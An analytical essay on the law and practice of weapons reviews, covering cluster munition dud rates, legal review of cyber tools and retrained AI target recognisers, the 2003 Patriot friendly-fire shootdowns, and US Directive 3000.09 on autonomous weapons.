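But the convention sets no standard for how well the sensors must recognise a target. A submunition that misidentified a bus as an armoured vehicle could hit it precisely and meet all five conditions. A legal reviewer would still have to examine the sensors under the general rule against indiscriminate weapons. These submunitions select their targets after the crew have fired, so they are already autonomous weapons under Crootof's broad definition.

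### The failed CCW protocol and the American standard

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Dublin treaty but took part in separate talks in the CCW. Germany had proposed there in 2007 that states stop using cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1 per cent or more. Like the manufacturer's figure of 0.06 per cent, this rate counted only armed duds. In the Norwegian trial about one dud in ten was armed, so at that ratio a bomblet with a total failure rate of almost 10 per cent could have met the proposed limit.

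CCW states negotiated for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a cluster munitions protocol. A 2010 draft would have exempted weapons described in a technical annex. The final draft, presented at the CCW's November 2011 review conference, would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones with a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism. The United States supported it because it would have applied to major military powers that had not joined the Dublin treaty. About fifty governments objected that it would give legal cover to weapons most of them had just banned, and the protocol failed for lack of consensus.

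Supporters were right that some limits on the largest stockpiles would have been better than none. But the M85 also had a safeguard, so there was little reason to trust that newer bomblets would leave few duds.

The United States also set its own standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), the Department of Defense decided in 2008 to reduce failure rates to 1 per cent or less after 2018. In November 2017 it essentially reversed this policy, which it could do without persuading any other government. Commanders could now use less reliable munitions in extreme situations, and the department would keep its existing stocks until it had better replacements, with no deadline.

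The United States has since turned back to Israel for replacements. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them.

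### Ukraine and Lithuania

The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). American officials said that no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets would fail. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid said that a failure rate of at least 20 per cent was more realistic, based on its experience of clearing the same M42 and M46 bomblets in other countries.

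That estimate does not come from a count in Ukraine, where conditions may differ. But the M42 and M46 are older and less advanced than the M85, so they are unlikely to do much better in combat. Ukraine wanted to use the weapons on its own territory and could reasonably accept some risk from duds to stop an invasion. It still needed a realistic failure rate to decide where to fire them and to plan clearance.

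In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. They had been in Turkish stockpiles for decades, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). This shipment may be even harder to assess than earlier ones, because test results from when the munitions were new would be a poor guide to how they work now.

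Lithuania left the convention on 6 March 2025, six months after giving formal notice. Its parliament had voted to withdraw in July 2024. No state had left before, and at least 47 countries condemned the move. In its notice, Lithuania claimed "significant advancements" in cluster munitions, including self-destruct mechanisms that would "minimize humanitarian concerns".

In response, Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study in September 2025. It said that no bomblet on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions, and suggested that governments buy guided shells or sensor-fuzed weapons instead. Lithuania is close to Russia and may have good military reasons to want cluster munitions. But after the experience with the M85, Lithuania's safety claim needs evidence from combat, or at least from trials on soft ground with old ammunition and full propellant charges.

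Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the convention has 112 parties and that none of them is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008. Handicap International reports that 42 parties have destroyed 179 million submunitions, and that none still has a declared stockpile to destroy.

States outside the treaty still use cluster munitions. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 during attacks and 117 from leftover bomblets. The 946 casualties would have occurred even if every bomblet had exploded as designed. Figures for a single year understate the harm from duds, because duds from 2025 may kill people for decades. The figures still support the negotiators' decision to limit the number of submunitions and require each to attack a single target.

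## Reviewing cyber tools and software that changes after approval

The M85's trials were misleading, but its design stayed the same between the test range and the battlefield. Engineers can replace a weapon's software overnight, however, and the reviewer's approval may then apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

Military lawyers already have some experience with software that changes after approval, because they review cyber tools, which are programs for disrupting, damaging or manipulating an enemy's computers. A cyber tool usually exploits a weakness in one particular system, so its makers adapt it to each target and have to change it again if the enemy repairs the weakness. Its effects also depend on the system it enters. A program that shuts down computers might do little harm in an office but kill patients in a hospital.

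### Which cyber tools count

Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about where computer code fits. The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding account by an international group of experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual treats a cyber tool as a weapon if its users or designers intend it to injure people or damage objects, according to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

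In *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations*, Biller and Schmitt (2019) disagreed with the manual, although Schmitt had edited it. They compared how recognised weapons cause damage and concluded that cyber tools are neither weapons nor means of warfare, but accepted that a cyber operation could be a method of warfare.

The distinction between means and methods of warfare makes little difference to parties to Additional Protocol I, which must review both, but it matters more for other states. The Tallinn experts thought customary law required every state to review cyber means of warfare, but they were divided over methods. If Biller and Schmitt are right that cyber tools are not means of warfare, a state outside the Protocol may have no duty to review a program that wrecks a power station. That seems a poor result for a rule meant to prevent unlawful harm.

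Governments have mostly kept their positions general. Australia and Canada say that some cyber capabilities need a review and others do not. Costa Rica is more specific and would include ransomware that a state designs for armed conflict or expects to use in it. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano write that weapons reviews do not cover tools intended only for use below the threshold of armed conflict.

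Even within the United States, the armed services differ on how they treat cyber capabilities. The Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) covers a cyber capability if it amounts to a cyber weapon. The Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018) states that cyber capabilities are not weapons, but requires lawyers to review them anyway. This requirement covers any program meant to "deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate" an adversary's information or systems, but not programs that only provide access to them. The Air Force's approach avoids the argument over whether a cyber capability is a weapon, and other states could easily copy it.

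An Air Force unit that requests a review must describe the tool, its intended use and the effects it can reasonably expect, and include any test results or computer models. The lawyer then applies much the same tests as for a bomb. A virus programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems would fail, according to the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war. The lawyer can leave legal questions about a particular attack to the unit using the tool, which must consider them later.

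### Germany's link with operational planning

In a 2021 position paper, the German government pointed out that forces usually tailor cyber tools to their targets, so developing a tool often coincides with planning a specific operation. The duties to review the tool and to take precautions in the attack remain separate, but lawyers may have to examine many of the same facts for both. They know which network the tool will enter, so they can ask what else depends on that network.

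Most of the Tallinn experts went further and thought that advice from a commander's legal adviser could replace a formal review. Buchan is more doubtful where AI is involved, because lawyers in the field may lack the technical knowledge to assess a complex system and may be unable to reach anyone who has it.

Vestner and Borgesano suggest the German approach as a model for AI. It would suit software that engineers adapt for one mission. But an army may use the same target recogniser in thousands of attacks, and a lawyer helping to plan one of them would see very little of the recogniser's overall record. Someone also has to examine the recogniser as a product, as reviewers do with ammunition.

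### When a change needs a new review

Changes to an AI system are harder to follow than an ordinary software update, where a programmer can read the corrected code. An image recogniser contains millions of numerical settings, which training adjusts until the system's answers match labelled examples. Retraining it on new examples changes many of those settings again. Because the same settings help it recognise many kinds of object, retraining that improves its performance on one kind can worsen its performance on another.

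States and experts have proposed several rules for which changes require a new legal review. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* calls for one after "significant changes" to a cyber tool, but not after minor changes that leave its operational effects the same. Vestner and Borgesano would apply this standard to AI, though they admit that the line between significant and minor changes is hard to draw.

The Air Force now requires legal review for fewer changes to cyber tools. In 2011 it required a review of every modified cyber tool, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Tools to Get Legal Review, Air Force Says*. In 2018 it exempted any "minor modification", meaning a change that operators need to deploy, use, control or recover the tool and that does not alter its intended effects. Lawyers therefore don't have to review every small repair. Weapons still need a review after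 any modification.

Buchan favours a "material change" test, applied case by case. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if it gains the ability to pursue attackers into theirs, but an AI-controlled drone does not need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel. Buchan also thinks a state must review a weapon again if the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon has not.

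### A recogniser that improves on average

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from a May 2025 symposium, US Army lawyers McKee and Colclough describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The other side responds with a software update.

Suppose engineers retrain the recogniser on pictures of tanks covered in tyres. The new version learns that dark, bulky objects piled on a vehicle are a sign of a disguised tank. Farm trailers loaded with sacks and old machinery look rather similar. The engineers test both versions on the same 10,000 pictures, with these invented results:

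| Vehicles in the test | Pictures | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | 4,000 | 3,400 (85%) | 3,880 (97%) |
| Loaded farm trailers | 200 | 196 (98%) | 140 (70%) |
| Other civilian vehicles | 5,800 | 5,684 (98%) | 5,742 (99%) |
| All vehicles | 10,000 | 9,280 (92.8%) | 9,762 (97.6%) |

The new version mistakes 60 of the 200 farm trailers for tanks, compared with four before. A reviewer might miss this, because overall accuracy rises by almost five percentage points and the total number of civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks falls from 120 to 118.

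The average also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test, where one civilian vehicle in thirty was a loaded trailer. In a farming district at harvest time, loaded trailers might be one in four. Among 1,000 civilian vehicles there, the old version would mistake about 20 for tanks and the new one about 83. The update would make the weapon about four times as dangerous to civilian traffic there, even though its test score had improved.

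Whether the update needs a new legal review depends on whose trigger applies:

| Trigger | Change that calls for a new review | Would it cover this update? |
|---|---|---|
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | A significant change | Unclear |
| US Air Force rule for cyber tools | More than a minor modification | Perhaps not, since the intended effects are the same |
| US Army rule for changes by soldiers | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Only if someone anticipates the errors |
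| British rule | Any change in use or capability | Yes |
| Belgian rule | A modification that alters the weapon's function | Probably not |

Buchan quotes the British rule. A 2016 ICRC blog post describes the Belgian rule and gives the example of an accessory added to an already approved weapon. The Air Force row shows what would happen if the Air Force's exemption for cyber tools also covered target recognisers.

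Most of these triggers require someone to judge how important a change is before anyone has examined it properly. The engineers meant only to help the weapon find tanks, so they could honestly describe the update as an improvement with the same purpose. The British trigger works better here because any change in capability, including an improvement, requires a review. But if an army updates its software every week, lawyers who apply that rule strictly may have time to do little more than sign each review.

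A more practical trigger would combine an automatic test with a legal review. Engineers would run every new version on a fixed set of pictures and report the results for each type of vehicle. If the system became noticeably worse on any protected type, the update would go to a reviewer before release. A change in the weapon's purpose, targets or area of use would also need review, whatever the test results. US rules on autonomous weapons already require some retesting, and negotiators in Geneva have discussed wording on modified weapons.

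Such a test would catch the farm trailers only if someone had listed them as a separate type. It would also miss a fault that both versions share. If engineers retrained the robot boat to steer better, for example, the old and new versions would both guard the right ship in every exercise, so the comparison would show nothing wrong.

### Learning during deployment

Retraining produces a fixed version that engineers can test before release, but some systems could keep learning while in use. Two initially identical copies might then behave differently after a month in different places, and neither would be quite the system that the reviewer approved.

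Buchan warns that a system that can learn may develop behaviour that breaks the law, however thoroughly its makers tested it. Vestner and Borgesano say states should take greater care with these systems because the results are hard to predict. Neither article gives a detailed method for reviewing them.

Repeated reviews in the field have a serious weakness, because a weapon could pass on Monday, learn something harmful on Tuesday and attack the wrong vehicle before the next check. How much this matters depends on what the system can learn. Occasional checks may be enough for a drone that is learning to save battery power in strong wind, but if it is learning which vehicles are tanks, a mistake could kill people before anyone finds it.

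For target recognition, it is safer to turn learning off during missions. Units could send their recordings to engineers, who would retrain the system, test it and release a new version. This would slow the army's response to enemy deception, but the reviewer would know which version the troops were using. A reviewer could also let a weapon learn within fixed limits, for example about navigation but not about targets, if engineers can show that the two are separate.

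### Reviews in stages

In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020), two Australian military law specialists argued that reviews of autonomous weapons are less useful than they could be because there is no standard method and few states are known to conduct reviews.

Copeland, an Australian Defence Force colonel, later proposed a method in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). A traditional review leaves it to commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, judge proportionality and take precautions. Because an autonomous weapon may carry out some of those tasks itself, Copeland would add a "functional review" of each task the law regulates.

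The reviewer would first decide how reliably the tank recogniser must tell tanks from civilian vehicles, then test it in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and enemy tactics. The reviewer would also decide how much human control the weapon needs and confirm who is responsible for it. The reviewer might then approve it for use in open desert but not in farmland.

Under Copeland's proposal, lawyers would advise the designers at the start, decide before use whether the weapon was lawful, and monitor it once it was in service. The Australian Defence Force added the functional review to its internal guide and, as of March 2024, planned to try it over the next 12 to 24 months.

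Buchan lists Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders among the scholars who want reviews throughout a weapon's life, but reads Article 36 as requiring another review only when the weapon changes materially. That is probably the better reading of "new" in the treaty. But a state cannot tell whether a learning system has changed materially unless someone keeps checking, so it may still need much of the monitoring that Copeland proposes.

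In 2016 the campaign group Article 36, drawing on work with Harvard's human rights clinic, suggested procedures that would start a further review whenever evidence of harm came to light. That would help with the farm trailers if investigators could identify what the weapon had hit, but only after it had killed people.

### Australia's system of control

Australia set out a broader scheme in a 2019 paper for the GGE, the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) describes its nine stages of control. They begin with the government's strategic priorities and include testing, a legal review before the weapon enters service, and rules for its use. After an operation, the force evaluates what happened and applies the lessons to the earlier stages.

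The idea is that people can control a weapon without approving each shot. Even a soldier's rifle reaches the battlefield only after officials choose it, engineers test it, lawyers review it and instructors train the soldier. Similarly, developers could program an autonomous weapon not to attack when it cannot adequately assess the likely harm to civilians.

Sanders thinks the scheme is useful but incomplete. It mostly describes what a modern military already does, so militaries can adopt it easily, but also without changing anything. It sets no standard for how well a weapon must perform to be lawful. Officials at each stage may also assume that legal compliance is somebody else's responsibility.

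The retrained recogniser shows how that could happen. The engineers report a better average score, the legal office sees no change in the weapon's purpose, and the commander relies on instructions that a reviewer wrote for the old version. Each has done part of their job, but nobody has checked how the new version handles farm trailers. Australia could reduce this risk by naming one official who must approve each new version and see its results for every type of vehicle.

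### Cost, speed and changes in the field

Repeated reviews cost money. Boulanin noted in 2015 that assessing autonomous systems takes significant technical and financial resources, and suggested that states share information to reduce the cost of testing. But an ally's test results may not help much if the two armies run different versions of the software or expect to meet different vehicles.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing it after delivery. The supplier may have extensive performance data, but contracts and trade secrets can keep reviewers from seeing it. An army's purchase contract should therefore give it the right to see test results for every update.

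Speed is the stronger objection. McKee and Colclough expect troops to need some updates within hours, and point to Ukraine, where each side quickly adapts to the other's inventions. In the US Army, one central office carries out the reviews for the Army's chief lawyer, an arrangement McKee and Colclough call "a single point of failure". If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer applies, and that office must review the weapon again.

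The Army had prepared for fast updates before current AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) published extracts from an Army regulation on rapidly reprogramming sensor-based weapons and electronic warfare systems. The regulation lets soldiers call on support from elsewhere to change how their equipment detects and classifies signals. The Army could deliver a retrained recognition model in the same way, provided that someone tests it before it reaches soldiers.

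McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in military units carry out a first review, with final approval from higher up. They would let the central office approve a basic system and leave later modifications to the regional command. They also suggest a faster central board that uses AI software to help sort urgent cases from routine ones. They want the Army to say more clearly when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a legal review.

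Regional review looks the most promising of these options because the central office could attach limits to the basic approval. The regional lawyer might release an update the same day if it kept the same kinds of target and did no worse on any type of civilian vehicle, and would send all other updates back to the central office. A unit's own lawyer would be faster, but probably wouldn't have the test pictures or an engineer to explain the results. Software that sorts cases by their paperwork could classify a dangerous update as routine, since the engineers would have described this one as an improvement.

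Some delay is still unavoidable, and troops waiting for an update may be unable to stop a disguised tank. In the meantime, a commander could use the weapon under direct human control, so that a person looks at each vehicle before the weapon fires.

### Does anyone review software that proposes targets?

Outsiders know very little about whether armed forces review decision-support systems. States usually keep their reviews secret, and many governments' general statements do not make clear whether reviews cover this kind of software.

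The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not other means of warfare. A 1979 Army definition, quoted by Buchan, limited a weapon system to the weapon and those components that directly cause injury or damage. A program that gives an analyst a list of names has no such direct effect, so it may well get no weapons review. But McKee and Colclough describe a Pentagon directive requiring that purchases of information systems also comply with the law of armed conflict. This requirement could involve a lawyer, but it is not evidence that anyone tests the software as they would a weapon.

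Israel supports legal reviews in general, but that does not establish whether it reviewed Lavender or Gospel. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel often pairs Lavender with a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Human analysts check the proposals from Lavender and Gospel, and intelligence officers make the final decisions.

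The case against reviewing software that proposes targets is that people still choose the targets and must obey the law when they do. US lawyers, for example, also review specific operations. Attacks also draw on maps, weather forecasts and intelligence reports, and a small review office could not examine them all. Some of the usual tests, such as whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, make little sense for software that produces a list of names.

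Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel are means of warfare because they directly affect Israel's ability to attack. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, whom Buchan cites, is less sure of that but argues that they are at least methods of warfare, so Article 36 would cover them either way. Goussac and Liivoja advise states to ask whether international law regulates what the software does, and not to spend too long on the definitions.

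The argument for reviewing systems that propose targets is stronger for parties to the Protocol, because its text covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. There are also far fewer of these systems than systems that inform an attack in some way. For the United States, which is not a party, whether to review them is mainly a question of policy.

The present uncertainty also produces odd results. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a reviewer must consider a targeting sensor when it is part of a missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it runs continuously from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. The retrained tank recogniser would therefore be reviewed if engineers connected it to a missile, but might not be if it sent the same wrong answers to an analyst.

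The analyst helps only if they can catch the mistake. They might recognise a farm trailer in the picture, but not if the software shows them only the words "armoured vehicle" and a grid reference. A reviewer could require the software to show the picture and give the analyst enough time to look at it.

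## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the US directive on autonomy in weapons

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an enemy missile on its radar screen, heading straight for the battery. The crew had little other information and fired. Its missile hit a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. Later in the invasion, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

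Patriot combines a radar, a control station in a van and several missile launchers. The US Army fielded it in 1984 to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that in 2003 Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that at least eight of those engagements succeeded.

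### An automatic mode from an older system

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

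Few friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space, but Patriot covers much lower and busier airspace, where the same logic was riskier. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle each step themselves. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army kept relying on automatic mode and cut crews' training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

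By 2003, Patriot's expected use differed greatly from the use described in its original guidance. A rule requiring a new review only for new hardware or software could have missed this change, because the system had included the automatic mode from the start.

### The Tornado

The battery in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles but could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identity check. The criteria were very broad because they were based on many types of missile from around the world. The Tornado met them as it began descending towards its base. The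 board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

In the identity check, called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The battery sent an encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The board concluded that the transponder's power supply had probably failed without setting off a cockpit warning. It found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the mission.

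Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board called this a contributing factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may be why the crew lacked the codes. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had also not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

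Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The board gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. They may measure from different starting points. The crew could perhaps have called the neighbouring battery in a minute, but ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the computer's answer. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

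According to the board, the crew launched the missile themselves, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew acted on the computer's classification. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That clears the crew of negligence, but it also means another crew following the same rules could have made the same mistake.

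### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to prevent automatic firing by keeping launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

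The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys a target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile for it to hit. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for one and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for failing to abort the shot. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles during the invasion.

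### Which faults were specification errors?

Patriot's criteria for identifying enemy anti-radiation missiles contained a specification error. A friendly jet could also meet them if it was descending and its transponder was silent. The computer applied the criteria correctly but misidentified a friendly jet as a missile. This was not goal misgeneralisation, because engineers had programmed the criteria and the system had not learned them.

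The transponder failure was an ordinary malfunction, but it became deadly because, under the rule, a missing reply was a sign of an enemy, even though Mode 4 often failed on friendly aircraft.

The F/A-18 case is harder to classify. The false track was a malfunction. The director's order resembles a specification error, because its wording did not match what the director wanted. But Patriot's designers had intended a ready launcher to fire in automatic mode, so the problem was more in the controls and training than in the firing rule. The seeker may also have had a specification error, if its rule was to hit any object it found near the predicted point without checking that the object was a ballistic missile. Public accounts give too little detail to be sure.

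| Fault | Type | Could testers have found it before the war? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria matched a descending jet | Specification error | Yes, and tests had already shown similar errors |
| Tornado's transponder did not reply | Malfunction | The general problem was obvious in exercises |
| Battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Human error | Only in an exercise with poor communications |
| Radar showed a false ballistic missile | Malfunction | Perhaps, with realistic interference |
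| Order to make launchers ready caused a launch | Confusing controls | Not in this form, because commanders adopted the standby procedure during the war |

### What tests had already shown

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Engineers did not fully correct this in later software, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators could make up for the errors but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board also found that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

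Ordinary test flights would probably not have led to a simulated shootdown. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had about a 2 per cent chance of producing a simulated shootdown.

A targeted test would have needed far fewer flights. Testers could have flown one aircraft towards a battery on a normal landing approach with its transponder off, or played recorded flight paths through the classification software. They would have had to think of that combination, but it was not unusual, since every returning aircraft has to descend and exercises had shown that transponders often failed to reply.

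A legal reviewer might have approved Patriot even with these results, because IHL does not prohibit accidentally killing one's own side. The results were still legally relevant, because a rule that misclassifies a Tornado as a missile could also misclassify an airliner. The US warship Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines that shootdown and the Patriot ones, and blames flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software.

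Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes one of the changes the Army made after the war, a setting called Weapon Safe that stops Patriot from attacking a target unless an operator consents. But when the Army tested new software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The request to release that software mostly left out the crews' problems and described the system as fine. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

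### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the January 2023 revision the first major update.

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous weapons, including those that an operator supervises and can override, so it would cover Patriot in automatic mode. It excludes cyber tools, mines and systems that are not weapons. It therefore probably would not cover software that only proposes targets to an analyst, as Israel's Lavender does.

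The directive's best-known rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum level. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that US officials avoided the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The paper quotes the US delegation in Geneva, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a computer's suggestions has control but exercises little judgment.

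The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits that description fairly well. But if pressing a button is not enough, the department needs a way to tell whether operators are exercising judgment, and the directive doesn't provide one. Hawley writes that Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", and that officials thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet it.

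The directive is more concrete about how controls should work. Controls must clearly show operators which actions they need to take and which the weapon will take itself. A warning that any ready launcher would fire at once might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown.

### Testing and retesting under the directive

The directive requires both verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles could have passed verification, because the computer followed them, but only validation could have shown that some friendly jets also met them.

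Testers must also try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Their main concern is an unintended engagement, which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on the cause. It covers the downing of the Tornado, and it would cover the robot boat if it left its supply ship and fired on a launch beside a tanker.

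A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from an operator. This rule could keep the robot boat from following a tanker out of its assigned area, but not from firing on a launch inside that area.

After the first operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features", using automated tools when feasible. The military department that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests, even if the software stays the same. In Iraq, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so this second rule might have prompted the Army to test Patriot in crowded skies. But the first rule protects only features already identified as critical, so it could miss the retrained tank recogniser's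 trouble with farm trailers.

Lawyers must also review each weapon the department intends to buy or modify.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

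The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second, there should be test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring the weapon in use. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

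The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels by striking equipment.
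- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles would probably be exempt. The exemption makes military sense, because a base under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a massed attack could overwhelm operators who had to control each shot. But the exemption depends on what the department intends a weapon to attack, and in 2003, too, the Army intended Patriot to attack only missiles.

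Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

The public does not know how often the department has used the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that said "no weapon system is known to have gone through" it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The department may have had no weapons that needed senior review, or it may have relied on exemptions or kept its reviews secret. Human Rights Watch considers the whole directive inadequate and wants more transparency about reviews. The department could publish the number of reviews and waivers each year without naming the weapons.

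### The push for speed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update the directive within 90 days. It also required a yearly review to keep pace with new technology, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, which could bring some programs like Lavender under the directive's testing rules.

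The deadline was in early September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions but not a full rewrite. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a new text.

Senator Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He warned that a rapid update to the directive could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what the department would do about that risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. His office listed six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

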